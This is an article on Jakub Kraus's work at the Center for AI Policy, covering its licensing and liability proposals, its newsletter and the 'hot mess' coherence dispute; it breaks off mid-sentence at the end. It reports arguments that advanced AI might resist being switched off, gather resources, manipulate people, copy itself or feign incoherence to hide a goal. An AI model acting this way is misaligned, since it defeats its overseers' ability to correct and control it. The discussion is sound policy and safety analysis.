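# Jakub Kraus at the Center for AI Policy: newsletter, legislative analysis and podcast

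## His route into AI policy and his early writing on AI risk

Jakub Kraus writes about artificial intelligence (AI) policy and edits other people's work on it. From 2023 to 2025 he worked at the Center for AI Policy (CAIP), a small Washington nonprofit that pressed the US Congress to put binding safety rules on the companies building the most powerful AI systems. He started its weekly newsletter and its podcast, ran many of its events and wrote about federal proposals. CAIP closed in 2025 when its money ran out. Before joining CAIP, Kraus did student organising and wrote about AI risk on two internet forums, LessWrong and the Effective Altruism (EA) Forum.

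### The Center for AI Policy

The Center for AI Policy (CAIP) began in June 2023 with four volunteers, none of whom had political experience, according to Jason Green-Lowe, who later became its executive director. In its launch announcement, CAIP said it aimed to build "stop button for AI" capacity in the US government. It wanted a federal authority that would monitor AI hardware, license advanced systems and hold developers strictly liable for extreme harms, even if no one could prove carelessness. The authority could also shut down AI development in a clear emergency. CAIP proposed this because it believed that governments would probably have to hold back unsafe AI development for several years, and that they could not do so without staff who understood the risks and control of computing resources.

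The proposals concerned frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. They were meant to reduce catastrophic risk, the chance that AI causes harm on the scale of mass death or lasting loss of human control. Green-Lowe named three dangers: AI might help someone make a biological weapon, it might improve itself at runaway speed, or people might gradually lose influence as machines took over more of what they do. By 2025 CAIP had softened its pitch. Green-Lowe wrote that CAIP was asking for a government able to impose a pause, not for a pause itself, because congressional staff responded to talk of a ban with blank stares and quickly ended the meeting.

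Meetings with those staff were the core of the work. CAIP was a 501(c)(4), a tax status that let it openly campaign for specific laws. By Green-Lowe's count in a fundraising appeal, it held 406 congressional meetings and 20 events in under two years, with never more than ten full-time employees. It held expert panels on subjects staffers already cared about, such as education or national security, and used them to meet offices that had never heard of CAIP. It also published model legislation and brought student groups to Capitol Hill to demonstrate AI risks. The meeting and event totals measure activity rather than influence. Green-Lowe's most concrete claim of influence is that three congressional offices accepted CAIP's edits to their draft bills. Green-Lowe did not name the offices, as Washington custom requires, and none of the three bills passed.

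At the time of the appeal, in May 2025, CAIP needed about $1.6 million a year, mostly for salaries and health insurance, and had about $150,000 left, enough to last the month. Open Philanthropy, Longview Philanthropy and several other funders had turned it down. Green-Lowe, its director, thought CAIP's reputation had quietly declined among donors, none of whom would give him a specific criticism. This is only his account, and he was asking for money, though he did concede that turnover had left CAIP short-staffed early on. The appeal failed, and Kraus told readers in *AI Policy Weekly #77* that CAIP was shutting down after two years for lack of funding and that he hoped to keep publishing similar analysis in a personal capacity.

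### Kraus's career

Kraus holds a bachelor's degree in data science and mathematics from the University of Michigan, where he led a student group called the Michigan AI Safety Initiative (MAISI). He was a research assistant at the Center for AI Safety, which is a separate organisation from CAIP. He also taught online courses on AI safety, including BlueDot Impact's AI Safety Fundamentals, for which he helped develop material.

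The Center for AI Policy (CAIP) named Kraus as chief operating officer in its launch announcement. Its staff page, *Jakub Kraus*, gives his later title, Technical Content Lead. The items under his name there date from October 2023 to March 2025 and include briefings for congressional staff on elections, the workforce, privacy, education and cybersecurity. Much of the founding team left after the first professional hires in the winter of 2023, but Kraus was still there when CAIP ran out of money.

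He then wrote about AI for Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, as a fellow of Tarbell, which supports journalists who cover AI. His Lawfare author page now describes him as an associate editor at the Center for AI Safety, where he once did research.

### Lists for newcomers, and a view about time

Kraus posted as JakubK on LessWrong and the EA Forum. LessWrong is a community devoted to better reasoning that spends much of its time on the dangers of advanced AI. The EA Forum belongs to effective altruism, a movement concerned with doing the most good with limited money and effort. Much of what he posted was lists, including a list of lists of course syllabi and a big list of icebreaker questions. These came from running a student group and were meant to make the work easier for the next organiser.

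His collection of AI safety videos includes YouTube channels, podcasts, suggested videos grouped under subjects such as career planning and individual researchers, and tips for people who run discussion groups. A list of technical exercises and projects was for readers who knew the basic arguments and wanted practice.

Kraus wrote the fullest of these guides after running the technical track of the AGI Safety Fundamentals course at Michigan, to suggest what participants might do next. "AGI" stands for artificial general intelligence, a system that matches people across most tasks. He pointed participants to career advisers, stipends for student research, machine-learning courses, newsletters and a long list of organisations. He also gave study advice, such as closing the book and trying to recall what was in it, and starting a project without waiting for a complete education.

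He warned readers of his list of organisations that "humanity could use a lot more time to prepare for advanced AI", and said he therefore opposed most work that significantly shortened that time, including some work at the top AI labs. In his view, a job could contribute to safety and still do harm if it sped up the technology. He opposed part of what OpenAI and DeepMind were doing but recommended their safety and governance jobs. He did not give Anthropic a blanket recommendation either, although it describes itself as a safety company, because projects like its Claude chatbot seemed to him to be accelerating progress. He added that some technical safety research is not very useful, even when it is well intentioned.

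This is close to the thinking in CAIP's launch announcement, which describes holding back AI development for several years. But the forum post advises students on where to work and doesn't propose a law, whereas CAIP's "stop button" was an organisation's position, signed by three people.

### Six paragraphs on AI risk

Kraus posted a six-paragraph answer on MAISI's website to the question of whether AI will really cause a catastrophe. It opens with "Hopefully not!" and a paragraph on AI's benefits, from health care to language translation. Kraus then describes the least speculative danger, which is that people could use AI to build weapons, spread fake news or strengthen oppressive governments.

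The main argument, in the third and fourth paragraphs, is that future systems may be able to form sophisticated plans and understand the world well enough to foresee obstacles. Such a system might gather resources or resist being switched off, because both help with many goals its designers could give it. The text refers readers to research on two ways a system can go wrong. In specification gaming, it satisfies the letter of its instructions but misses their purpose. In goal misgeneralization, it learns a goal that fits its training and keeps pursuing it in new situations where the goal no longer fits. Kraus doubted that people could simply stop such a system, based on what existing programs could already do. Meta's Cicero had negotiated at human level in the board game Diplomacy, Codex could write computer code, and WebGPT and ACT-1 could act on the internet. A system with all these abilities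 might manipulate people or hack computers, steal money, buy more computing power and run copies of itself.

Newer systems have long since overtaken the examples, which date from around 2022, and the argument no longer needs them. But it does need to link a machine's skills to its motives. Cicero and Codex showed that machines could negotiate and program, but gave no evidence that a machine would want to avoid being switched off. Kraus based that claim on the reasoning about useful strategies, which he labelled as more speculative.

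In the fifth paragraph, Kraus allowed that none of this might happen and turned to expert opinion. In AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022), 48% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance that the long-run effect of advanced AI would be extremely bad, with human extinction as the example, while 25% put the chance at zero. Kraus quoted both figures, which was fair to the sceptics, but left out the median answer of 5%, which would have told a newcomer more about the typical respondent. Only about 17% of the researchers approached had replied, so people with strong feelings may be over-represented. The share giving at least a 10% chance fell to 38% in the follow-up study, which is quoted in IFLScience's *Many artificial intelligence researchers think there's a chance AI could destroy humanity*.

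In the last paragraph, Kraus wrote that the world might have little time to react if AI began to cause serious trouble. He thought this was perhaps the biggest problem of all.

### The "hot mess" dispute

In March 2023 Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, a senior researcher at Google Brain who had helped to invent the diffusion models behind many image generators, challenged one assumption in arguments of this sort. In the familiar story of disaster, a superintelligent machine has a slightly wrong goal and pursues it so single-mindedly that it takes over the world. His essay, *The hot mess theory of AI misalignment*, argued that this requires "supercoherence", meaning that the machine's actions serve one consistent set of goals far more closely than those of any person or institution. He pointed out that humans are the most intelligent animals, yet constantly act against their own goals. He suggested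 that greater intelligence might make an agent less coherent, in which case an advanced AI would be a "hot mess" that pursues no goal relentlessly.

To test the idea, Sohl-Dickstein recruited 14 acquaintances with backgrounds in neuroscience and machine learning. Four of them listed 60 entities, made up of machine-learning models, non-human organisms, well-known people and human institutions. Five people, one of whom had also helped with the lists, then ranked all 60 by intelligence. Six others ranked them by coherence, meaning how well each entity's behaviour fitted the pursuit of a single fixed goal. He did not tell the participants his hypothesis.

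Entities that one group placed higher for intelligence tended to come lower for coherence in the other group's rankings. This held for living creatures, for organisations and for AI models. But while the raters largely agreed about intelligence, they disagreed widely about coherence. Sohl-Dickstein presented the exercise as a pilot and supplied several objections himself. A crow may look less coherent than a sea anemone only because people understand fewer of the crow's reasons. Nor does a drop in coherence have to make an agent less effective. He suggested a rough formula:

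effective capability = total capability × fraction applied coherently

If total capability rises tenfold while the coherent fraction halves, the agent is still five times as effective as before.

Kraus posted his notes on the essay soon afterwards. He called the experiment a cool idea and the arguments reasonable and made in good faith, but considered the result weak evidence. He thought fourteen people were too few, and the disagreement over coherence suggested to him that the raters were measuring different things. Some might have rated an entity less coherent because it had several distinct personalities, which would not make a superintelligent entity safe. He added that a language model can play many characters, some of them strongly goal-directed. The trend might also fail for systems much more intelligent than anything on the list. He compared this problem to testing a drug on mice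 and hoping the result holds for people.

Kraus's main objection, which would stand even if the survey were flawless, was that an agent needs to be only somewhat coherent to be dangerous. He asked readers to imagine giving the US Congress, or a random person, the power to achieve almost anything they want. The raters had put both among the least coherent entities of their kind, but Kraus thought either would still pursue useful intermediate goals effectively. The example shows that an incoherent agent with enormous power is frightening, but it assumes the agent already has that power, and Sohl-Dickstein's doubt was partly about whether an incoherent agent would ever gain it.

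They also differed about warning signs. Sohl-Dickstein expected incoherence to be obvious at every stage of development. Kraus asked whether it had been obvious in DALL-E 2, an image generator, and pointed out that a very clever and coherent system could pretend to be incoherent. He granted that the language models of the time might lack clear goals, but said that people had every incentive to build goal-directed systems out of them and that early attempts such as AutoGPT already existed. Kraus agreed with Sohl-Dickstein that an objective measure of coherence would be a major research contribution, and encouraged him to work on one.

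### A test on AI models

Sohl-Dickstein did so, with a team from a fellowship program at Anthropic, which he had since joined. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, replaced the opinions of raters with repeated trials. They gave a model the same task at least 30 times and divided its error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is the error that stays the same from one attempt to the next, as when a model picks the same wrong answer every time. Variance is the error that changes between attempts. Their measure, error-incoherence, is variance divided by total error. It runs from 0, when every failure is alike, to 1, when the failures have no pattern.

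In the programming task, each attempt at a piece of code passes or fails a set of automatic checks. If a check fails in all 30 attempts, the error is 1, all of it bias, and error-incoherence is 0. If the check passes in 27 attempts and fails in three, the error is 0.1. Bias² accounts for 0.01 of that and variance for 0.09, so error-incoherence is 0.9. The model that nearly always succeeds gets the much higher score because error-incoherence measures the share of error due to variance, not how often the model fails.

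The team tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family on science and general-knowledge questions, programming problems and questions about AI safety, such as how a model would respond to being disconnected. They also trained small models to imitate a procedure that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a function.

Length had the clearest effect. The longer a model reasoned, or the more actions it took, the larger the share of its error that came from variance. Harder questions tend to need longer reasoning, so the researchers also compared attempts at the same question. Attempts longer than the median for that question were noticeably more incoherent, though about equally accurate. Model size had mixed effects. Larger Qwen3 models made more consistent errors on easy questions but somewhat less consistent errors on the hardest ones, though the latter trend was noisy.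 In the imitation task, larger models learned the right target faster than they learned to move towards it reliably. Averaging several answers cut the variance, as expected from theory, but an agent acting in the world often cannot undo an action and try again.

On LessWrong, RobertM sharply criticized the paper in *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* (2026), objecting that its measure has little to do with what people ordinarily mean by incoherence. RobertM argued that a model with tiny errors, nearly all of them variance, would score as extremely incoherent, but that this would not show that it was incapable of pursuing a harmful goal. RobertM also read the results on model size as leaning against the hot mess theory. In reply, the research team accepted that the word "coherence" had caused confusion and that some of the writing overstated the implications for superintelligence.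 The revised version uses the term "error-incoherence" throughout.

Sohl-Dickstein apologised for a sloppy blog post but stood by the paper. He argued that measured trends are a better guide to future systems than thought experiments. He also defended the findings on size, saying that two of three settings showed a robust link between intelligence and incoherence. One of those two is the 2023 survey, which the paper reprints, so Kraus's complaints about the survey's size and raters also apply to this defence.

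*Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* questions the finding about length. It suggests that a long chain of reasoning can make more of the answer choices look plausible than a short one can. The scatter would then come from the questions, whichever model was answering. The correlation would still hold, but it would be weaker evidence about the models.

Kraus's complaint about sample size no longer applies, at least to the AI models, because thousands of recorded answers have replaced a handful of friends. The new measure also resolves his complaint about inconsistent ratings, though it is exact because it covers something narrower than the quality the raters disagreed about. His worry about extrapolation still applies, because the models date from mid-2025 or earlier, stronger ones have replaced them, and the trend with size was mixed even then. His point about a system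 that pretends also still applies, because the method needs tasks with a known right answer and cannot reveal a hidden goal.

The paper even lends some support to the fear in Kraus's six paragraphs. Hägele and colleagues warn that if developers train a system towards a badly chosen goal, this mistake could come to account for most of its errors as the system grows more capable and other sources of error shrink. The system would then consistently pursue the wrong goal. No experiment in the paper bears on whether a catastrophe requires high coherence. Kraus had ended his notes by endorsing the researcher Lauro Langosco's suggestion to set coherence aside and ask how much influence a system exerts on its environment, which nobody in this dispute has measured.

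## His analysis of federal AI legislation

About seven months after Sohl-Dickstein's essay appeared, Kraus's work shifted from how a dangerous AI might behave to how a government could respond. In *Strengths of Hawley and Blumenthal's Framework* (2023), the Center for AI Policy (CAIP) backed a plan for AI law that two US senators had published the month before. CAIP lists the paper on Kraus's staff page, but the text uses "we" for the organisation, so its positions are CAIP's and may not all be his.

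The senators were Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, who together led the Senate subcommittee on privacy, technology and the law. Their framework, which Blumenthal's office released, had five headings: licensing under an independent body, legal accountability, national security, transparency, and protection for consumers and children. CAIP also discussed five provisions, but three of them (licences, safety practices and the oversight body) came from the licensing heading. The other two were liability and national security. CAIP left out the rest, such as watermarks on deepfakes and a right to human review of automated decisions. This selection suits CAIP's main concern, which is catastrophic risk.

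### Licences and their thresholds

Hawley and Blumenthal wanted companies that build "sophisticated general-purpose A.I. models (e.g., GPT-4)" to register with the new body and obtain a licence. CAIP agreed because it believed that such models were already showing dangerous abilities, such as helping non-experts cause a pandemic, and that their makers could not predict when the next ability would emerge. It asked the senators to specify which systems needed a licence, and proposed requiring one for any system that crossed at least one of several thresholds. A "fast-track" form would be used to clear systems that obviously posed no catastrophic risk, such as software for self-driving vehicles or fraud detection.

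CAIP had drawn up a set of thresholds for its launch earlier in 2023 and was still revising them, so the launch figures only roughly indicate its thinking in October. One threshold was a score of 70% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering dozens of academic subjects. The others were for training cost, the amount of training data (one trillion tokens, or word fragments) and the number of parameters, the adjustable values inside a model. Thomas Larsen, CAIP's executive director at the time, gave the parameter threshold as 70 billion, while a critic discussing the launch gave it as 80 billion.

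Larsen chose 70% because Llama 2, the best model then free to download, scored 68.9%. He saw little point in regulating models weaker than one people could already download. He thought existing models probably could not cause a catastrophe, and he wanted the government's authority to begin well before any model could. Critics in the Center for AI Policy's launch thread replied that the data threshold would cover nearly every open language model of the previous six months, and Larsen dropped it. They also pointed out that dozens of modified versions of Llama 2 already scored above 70%.

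By October CAIP was asking for thresholds that the oversight body could adjust as algorithms became more efficient. It pointed to Anthropic's use of "effective compute", which in simplified form is:

effective compute = actual compute × gain in algorithmic efficiency

A commenter on the launch thread had given an example. If training runs became dangerous at 10²⁷ operations and efficiency doubled every year, a run of 10²⁴ operations would be equally dangerous after ten years, because ten doublings multiply efficiency by about 1,000. To guard against the same capability, a regulator would then have to lower the limit on raw compute a thousandfold, and the limit would apply to far more developers. CAIP had said its proposals would not impede the vast majority of developers. Whether that remained true over a decade would depend heavily on how well the fast track worked.

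### Safety practices, oversight and proliferation

Under the senators' plan, a company would need programmes for risk management, pre-release testing, data governance and reporting of harmful incidents to get a licence. CAIP supported these conditions because it expected that runaway AI progress could pose catastrophic risks within three to ten years, a period that began in late 2026. It wanted the licensing body to examine a developer's technical safeguards and their limits, its protection against theft, and its tests for AI abilities such as bioweapon design, self-replication and strategic deception. CAIP quoted OpenAI's admission that its methods for controlling models would not scale to superintelligence.

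The oversight body would also monitor the technology and its economic effects, which CAIP compared to installing smoke alarms. CAIP suggested giving the body a registry of high-performance AI chips. Anyone who sold or transferred such a chip would report the change of ownership. Because the leading models need thousands of these chips, officials could use the registry to see who was able to train one. It would be less useful against developers who needed fewer chips because they trained models more efficiently or copied someone else's work.

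The senators proposed export controls and sanctions to prevent the proliferation of advanced models and hardware to China, Russia and other adversaries. CAIP thought concentrating breakthroughs in America would make it easier for companies to slow down together if they saw a serious danger. It asked for strict security at AI companies and more money for the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department office that enforces chip controls. It also wanted a "Global AI Security Forum", warning that if a country rushed ahead alone, AI itself could win the race.

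### Who pays for a disaster

The senators wanted regulators and private citizens to be able to sue AI companies over harm. They also wanted Congress to clarify that Section 230, which shields websites from lawsuits over what their users post, does not cover AI. CAIP added an explicit duty of care, which would settle in advance that developers of advanced AI owe the public reasonable caution. Most state courts decide that question with unpredictable multi-factor tests. CAIP also proposed joint and several liability, which lets a victim recover the full damages from any one responsible party. For models that caused more than $100 million in death, injury or property damage, it proposed strict liability, which does not require proof of carelessness.

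In a hypothetical case, a man who has $2 million uses an AI model to sabotage a chemical plant and causes $150 million in damage. If the victims prove that the developer was careless, the court assigns 80% of the blame to the man and 20% to the developer.

| Rule | Victims prove carelessness | Victims cannot prove it |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary negligence, each party paying its own share | Man pays $2 million, developer $30 million; $118 million goes unpaid | Man pays $2 million, developer nothing; $148 million goes unpaid |
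| Negligence with joint and several liability | Man pays $2 million, developer $148 million | Man pays $2 million, developer nothing; $148 million goes unpaid |
| Strict liability combined with joint and several liability | Man pays $2 million, developer $148 million | Man pays $2 million, developer $148 million |

Joint and several liability helps victims when the culprit cannot pay, but they must still prove their case against the developer. Strict liability removes the need to prove carelessness, but only when the damage is above the threshold. If the same attack had caused $90 million in damage, the developer would have owed nothing unless the victims could prove it had been careless.

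CAIP defended the $100 million threshold by writing that when losses exceed it, "it is fair to assume that the developer was careless." But the size of a loss also depends on the attacker's skill, the value of the target and how many people use the model. Suppose 80 of 100 developers are careful and each has a 1% chance per year of a disaster this large, while the other 20 are careless and each has a 5% chance. The careful group would cause an average of 0.8 disasters a year and the careless group 1.0. A disaster would raise the probability that its developer was careless from 20% to about 56%, but careful developers would still cause about 44% of disasters. Numbers like these might justify making the developer prove that it took care, which is a milder rule than strict liability.

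CAIP's better argument in the same passage was that AI changes so quickly that any detailed standard of care could be obsolete within a few years, leaving courts with no reliable way to judge carelessness. Strict liability avoids this problem by making developers pay for the risks they create, however careful they are. But developers cannot pay more than they and their insurers have, so strict liability gives weaker protection against the largest disasters.

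### CAIP's own bills

CAIP turned these ideas into a full draft law, the *Responsible Advanced AI Act* (2024), which was its first piece of model legislation. The act was the organisation's work, and CAIP does not list it among Kraus's publications. Zvi Mowshowitz went through it section by section in *RTFB*, written for his AI newsletter.

The bill would have created a federal agency and sorted AI systems into levels of concern. A system trained with fewer than 10²⁴ operations would initially face no restrictions. Above that threshold, a developer would have to register its training plan, test the system every month, and stop training and report if the system scored 80% on any specified benchmark. High-concern systems would need separate permits for hardware, training, possession of the model's weights (its learned parameters) and release to users. A panel of three randomly chosen judges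 would score each application within 60 days. The bill also included CAIP's liability rules and prison terms of 10 to 25 years for serious violations, such as training a model after the agency had refused a permit. In an emergency, the President could seize model weights or halt frontier AI work for up to a year without congressional approval.

Zvi supported most of the core ideas and called the bill forceful, flawed and thoughtful. He thought the 10²⁴ threshold was too low and worried about how much discretion officials would have. Applicants would be scored partly on their reputation, so a company could spend heavily on preparing a model without knowing what would win approval, and officials could shut out newcomers or people they disliked. He also saw no way for a high-concern model with freely downloadable weights to pass, because the criteria for release included plans to monitor a system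 and shut it down, which nobody can do once copies have spread widely. He accepted this restriction as necessary for taking the danger seriously.

Will Duffield of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, called the bill an "abjectly unconstitutional system of prior restraint", meaning that the government would block speech before it happened. Critics of CAIP's launch proposal had objected to licensing on more practical grounds. One argued that an agency with authority over many harmless models would receive thousands of applications, and that it could either scrutinise them all and become so hated that Congress abolished it, or approve them all without scrutiny. Another feared that the agency's approved safety methods would be months or even decades out of date.

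The 2024 bill partly addressed the complaint about volume, with lighter duties for weaker systems and a fast-track form of less than two pages. It did not address Duffield's complaint, which applies to any permit system, however efficient. Defenders of licensing pointed out that the government already restricts drugs and weapons, but that does not settle whether publishing a model counts as speech.

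In April 2025, weeks before it ran out of money, the Center for AI Policy (2025) released a narrower version, the Responsible AI Act. It exempted developers who spent less than $1 billion on training, a hundred times the $10 million threshold that one critic had suggested in 2023. Private auditors would first certify that a system had adequate safeguards, and a new federal office would then review the audit and decide whether to issue a permit for release. The role for outside experts was new, but the government kept the power to refuse a permit.

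### Kraus's article and the staff briefings

*Biden's Final AI Flurry Raises Important Questions for President Trump to Answer* (2025), which Kraus wrote for the Center for AI Policy, gives a timeline of eleven days in January. Between January 13 and 16, the Biden administration issued two sets of chip export controls, along with executive orders on AI infrastructure and cybersecurity. Donald Trump revoked Biden's main AI order on his first day in office, and on January 23 he called for a new action plan by July. He had so far left the measures from Biden's last week in place, which Kraus thought understandable because many served aims that both presidents shared and the chip rules were too complicated to change quickly.

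He ended with six questions for the new administration. He asked how much money BIS needed to stop chip smuggling and what security would protect AI companies from spies, both themes from the 2023 paper. He also asked which test results should lead to limits on exporting a model's weights, and whether large AI developers counted as critical infrastructure, whose operators must promptly report cyber incidents. None of the questions was about licensing, although CAIP published its second permit bill three months later.

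The Center for AI Policy also lists six briefings for congressional staff under his name, from January 2024 to March 2025. The first was about Biden's executive order on AI.

### The bills CAIP endorsed

In the newsletter's last issue, Kraus named eight bipartisan bills that CAIP had endorsed and Congress had not passed. He urged lawmakers to pass them "without delay", but some had already expired. The Center for AI Policy's *Bill Endorsements* dates the CREATE AI Act, which would widen access to AI computing power, to 2023 and the Secure AI Act to 2024. Senators introduced the Preserving American Dominance in AI Act, which would have put frontier models under federal oversight, in December 2024. All three lapsed when that Congress ended in January 2025, so lawmakers would have had to reintroduce them.

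The AI Whistleblower Protection Act was still pending when Kraus wrote. Republican senator Chuck Grassley introduced it in May 2025 and it went to committee, but a year later Bill Sponsor, a site that tracks legislation, showed no vote in either chamber. It is less clear what happened to the other bills, including the Chip Security Act, which would require a way to verify the location of advanced chips before export.

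### What lawmakers did instead

Hawley and Blumenthal themselves no longer proposed immediate licensing in their Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, introduced in September 2025. The bill would make developers give the Energy Department detailed information about an advanced system before deploying it. Within 360 days, the department would recommend a permanent form of oversight to Congress, possibly including licensing. MIRI, a research institute that wants to prevent the premature development of superintelligence, welcomed the bill in *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act* (2025) but wanted disclosure to begin before training.

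Reason's *Josh Hawley and Democrat Allies Target AI With New Legal and Regulatory Regime* opposed the bill, citing fines of $1 million a day and quoting the policy analyst Dean Ball, who called it "a federally mandated veto point on the future of AI." MIRI says the bill imposes a duty to disclose, while Reason says it requires testing and approval. Ball's objection is much stronger if Reason is right. Hawley pursued liability separately in the AI LEAD Act, which would treat AI systems as products. Reason says the act would make developers liable for failing to take reasonable care, which is closer to CAIP's duty of care than to strict liability.

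States went further, though mainly by requiring disclosure. California's SB 53 requires companies that develop the most powerful models and have over $500 million in annual revenue to publish their plans for managing catastrophic risk. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection called this approach very light-touch. New York passed a similar law, which takes effect in January 2027, and Illinois added independent audits. According to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, US frontier bills define catastrophic risk by more than 50 to 100 deaths or more than $1 billion in damage. The $1 billion threshold is ten times CAIP's, though CAIP was deciding who should pay, while the states are deciding what companies must plan for.

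The federal government came closest to licensing AI through executive action. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) describes an executive order that set up voluntary testing of models' hacking abilities before release. On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department also used export controls to bar foreign nationals from Anthropic's Fable 5 model, which in practice forced the company to withdraw it from the public until July 1. CAIP had supported export controls as a way to keep American AI from adversaries, but here officials used them to stop an American release.

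Bullock called this a de facto licensing regime and objected that it gave the company no due process. It also lacked the clear criteria that CAIP had asked for in 2023. The order itself did not publicly define "covered frontier models," according to the Federation of American Scientists' *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows Exploring Public Policy at the Frontier*, and officials would decide which models qualified through a classified process.

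The Great American AI Act, a draft released in June 2026, comes closer to CAIP's idea of an oversight body. Its sponsors are Lori Trahan, a Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a Republican. CAIP had endorsed Obernolte's earlier AI Advancement and Reliability Act. The draft would give the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the government's AI testing centre, $100 million a year and the power to license independent auditors. Frontier developers would have to hire those auditors, much as in CAIP's 2025 bill, but would not need a permit to release a model. Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far* describes the audit rules as stronger than those in Illinois. Bullock points out that auditors in Illinois, who are paid by the companies they inspect, could compete to be lenient.

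Bullock found it unclear what would happen if an auditor judged a company's safeguards inadequate. He preferred Grassley's whistleblower bill because the draft protects only employees who report a violation of federal law, and a dangerous project may be legal. His main objection was to preemption. For three years, the draft would override any state law "specifically regulating" the development of AI models, a phrase no court has interpreted. Bullock thought this provision would affect more than the frontier laws in California, New York and Illinois, and concluded that Congress should not pass the draft as written. As of July 2026, its sponsors had not formally introduced it.

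## The weekly newsletter and his articles on AI progress

The Center for AI Policy published nearly 90 opinion pieces between September 2023 and May 2025, and its staff page credits two of them to Kraus. He wrote regularly for the center's newsletter, AI Policy Weekly, which came out almost every week for about a year and a half.

### Three stories and a quotation

The newsletter began in December 2023 as "3-Shot Learning". Kraus recalled the old name in the last issue, adding only "IYKYK" ("if you know, you know"). The name is probably a play on "few-shot learning", a machine learning term. In few-shot learning, as IBM's *What is few-shot learning?* explains, a model learns from a very small number of labelled examples, and researchers put a number before "shot" to say how many. Each issue of the newsletter had three stories, which matches the "3" in the name.

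Kraus was the newsletter's primary author and chose its stories for people who work on AI policy in the United States. The newsletter directory Reletter lists 78 posts for *AI Policy Weekly*, all free. Seventy-seven were numbered issues, and the other recommended a different newsletter after CAIP had stopped work. Each issue had three stories, so Kraus covered about 230 developments.

Many of the headlines near the end came from federal agencies. Issue 74 opened with the Trump administration's "skinny" (outline) budget, issue 75 with a Copyright Office report on AI training, and issue 76 with the administration's moves on AI infrastructure. Kraus also followed the industry closely. In 2024 his hardware stories included Meta's purchase of hundreds of thousands of advanced chips and Microsoft's 20-year deal to buy power from a revived reactor at Three Mile Island. He also reported a projection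 by Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory that data centres would use about 6.7 to 12% of US electricity by 2028.

Every issue ended with a quotation. For the fourth, Kraus chose a line that Sam Altman had posted on his personal blog shortly after returning as head of OpenAI: "Incentives are superpowers; set them carefully." Kraus used it again to end the last issue, this time to support CAIP's belief that the most powerful AI companies need better incentives to prevent catastrophic harm. Altman's sentence is general advice and mentions neither AI nor regulation.

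The newsletter also carried CAIP's own news. In the last issue, Kraus told readers about Claudia Wilson's estimate of what CAIP's model legislation would cost government and business. He also linked to Joe Kwon's report on AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks on their own, and Kwon's article urging companies to share their methods for testing models. CAIP could be much harsher outside the newsletter, as in its October 2024 opinion piece titled "Sam Altman's Dangerous and Unquenchable Craving for Power".

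### The argument of the last issue

In issue 77, Kraus replaced the usual three stories with three trends from the newsletter's lifetime. He presented them as core beliefs behind CAIP's perspective, arguing that AI is already powerful, that enormous spending on hardware will make it more so, and that Congress has not finished preparing.

Kraus supported the claim about power with a list of 32 things AI could do, most of them new in the previous three years. One model had learned to translate English into Kalamang, a language with fewer than 200 speakers, from a single prompt. Another had consulted with patients by text chat about as well as qualified primary care doctors. The list also included lighter items, such as booking a restaurant table and preserving Darth Vader's voice. Many different systems did these things, including robots and specialised scientific models, and Kraus did not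 say how often they failed, so the list is good evidence of the field's range but weaker evidence of what any single system can do.

One item was solving problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school students, at the level of a silver medallist. Kraus left out some conditions of that 2024 result. The Week's *Deep thoughts* reports that Google's system took several days and that human experts first had to translate the questions into a programming language. A year later a Google DeepMind system reached the gold standard, as did an experimental OpenAI model, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #60* (2025).

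On hardware, Kraus first noted that in 2012 researchers trained one of the world's best AI models on two chips, while the top models of 2025 needed tens of thousands. He explained that more chips bring better AI because developers can train larger models on more data and run more experiments, some of which lead to more efficient ways of training. Spending on chips therefore also speeds up software progress.

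Many of the sums he listed were promises. OpenAI's Stargate project "intends to invest $500 billion" over four years, and the European Union hoped to mobilise €200 billion. Adding the figures together would also count some money twice, because some of the $300 billion that Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft planned to spend in 2025 would become revenue for chipmakers on the same list.

Nvidia's sales are firmer evidence, since customers had bought the chips. Kraus reported that the company's quarterly data-centre revenue had reached $39.1 billion, up from $3.3 billion just over three years earlier. Revenue had therefore grown almost twelvefold, more than doubling each year on average.

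Kraus's forecast that AI would keep advancing has been right so far. But governments can slow the spread of supercomputers, which he treated as almost inevitable. In July 2026, Transformer's *Kimi K3 is no reason for China panic* reported that New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, had imposed a one-year moratorium on building new data centres that draw more than 50 megawatts.

### Whether Congress had prepared

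Kraus listed what Congress had passed since December 2023. Lawmakers had set up defence programmes, including exercises that simulate cyber threats, and created an advisory committee on unmanned aircraft. They had curbed the publication of intimate images without consent and passed a law that might force TikTok to be sold or banned. Two other laws made it easier to build nuclear plants and chip factories, which could help the AI industry grow faster. None of the laws, as Kraus described them, required developers of powerful models to test them for catastrophic risks. The Senate and House had also produced a roadmap and a 273-page report, but these only made recommendations.

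His claim about Congress rests on this record rather than on the capabilities and the spending, because a reader could accept every item on both lists and still conclude that Congress should help America build AI faster. To reach CAIP's conclusion, the reader must also believe that stronger AI brings dangers existing law cannot handle, and that the bills CAIP endorsed would reduce them. Kraus mentioned biological weapons and cyberattacks when he described those bills, but he did not argue in the issue that AI made either more likely. One of the bills, the CREATE AI Act, would widen access to computing power, so its value as preparation depends on who uses that power and for what.

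The annual defence bill was a possible way for Congress to pass some of this. Kraus noted that Congress had put AI programmes into it two years running. In July 2026 Transformer reported that three bills restricting chip exports to China were set to enter the Senate's version of that year's defence bill.

### Emergent behaviour

Kraus had written about the missing step from stronger AI to dangerous AI a year earlier. The Center for AI Policy's *Overview of Emergent and Novel Behavior in AI Systems* (2024), an explainer that CAIP lists among his work, defines behaviour as emergent when a system suddenly develops a significant new capability or character after a small, gradual change in its parts. Water, for example, mostly stays in its container as it warms, but escapes as gas once it boils. Similarly, heat builds up in a burning room until everything in it ignites at once, which firefighters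 call flashover.

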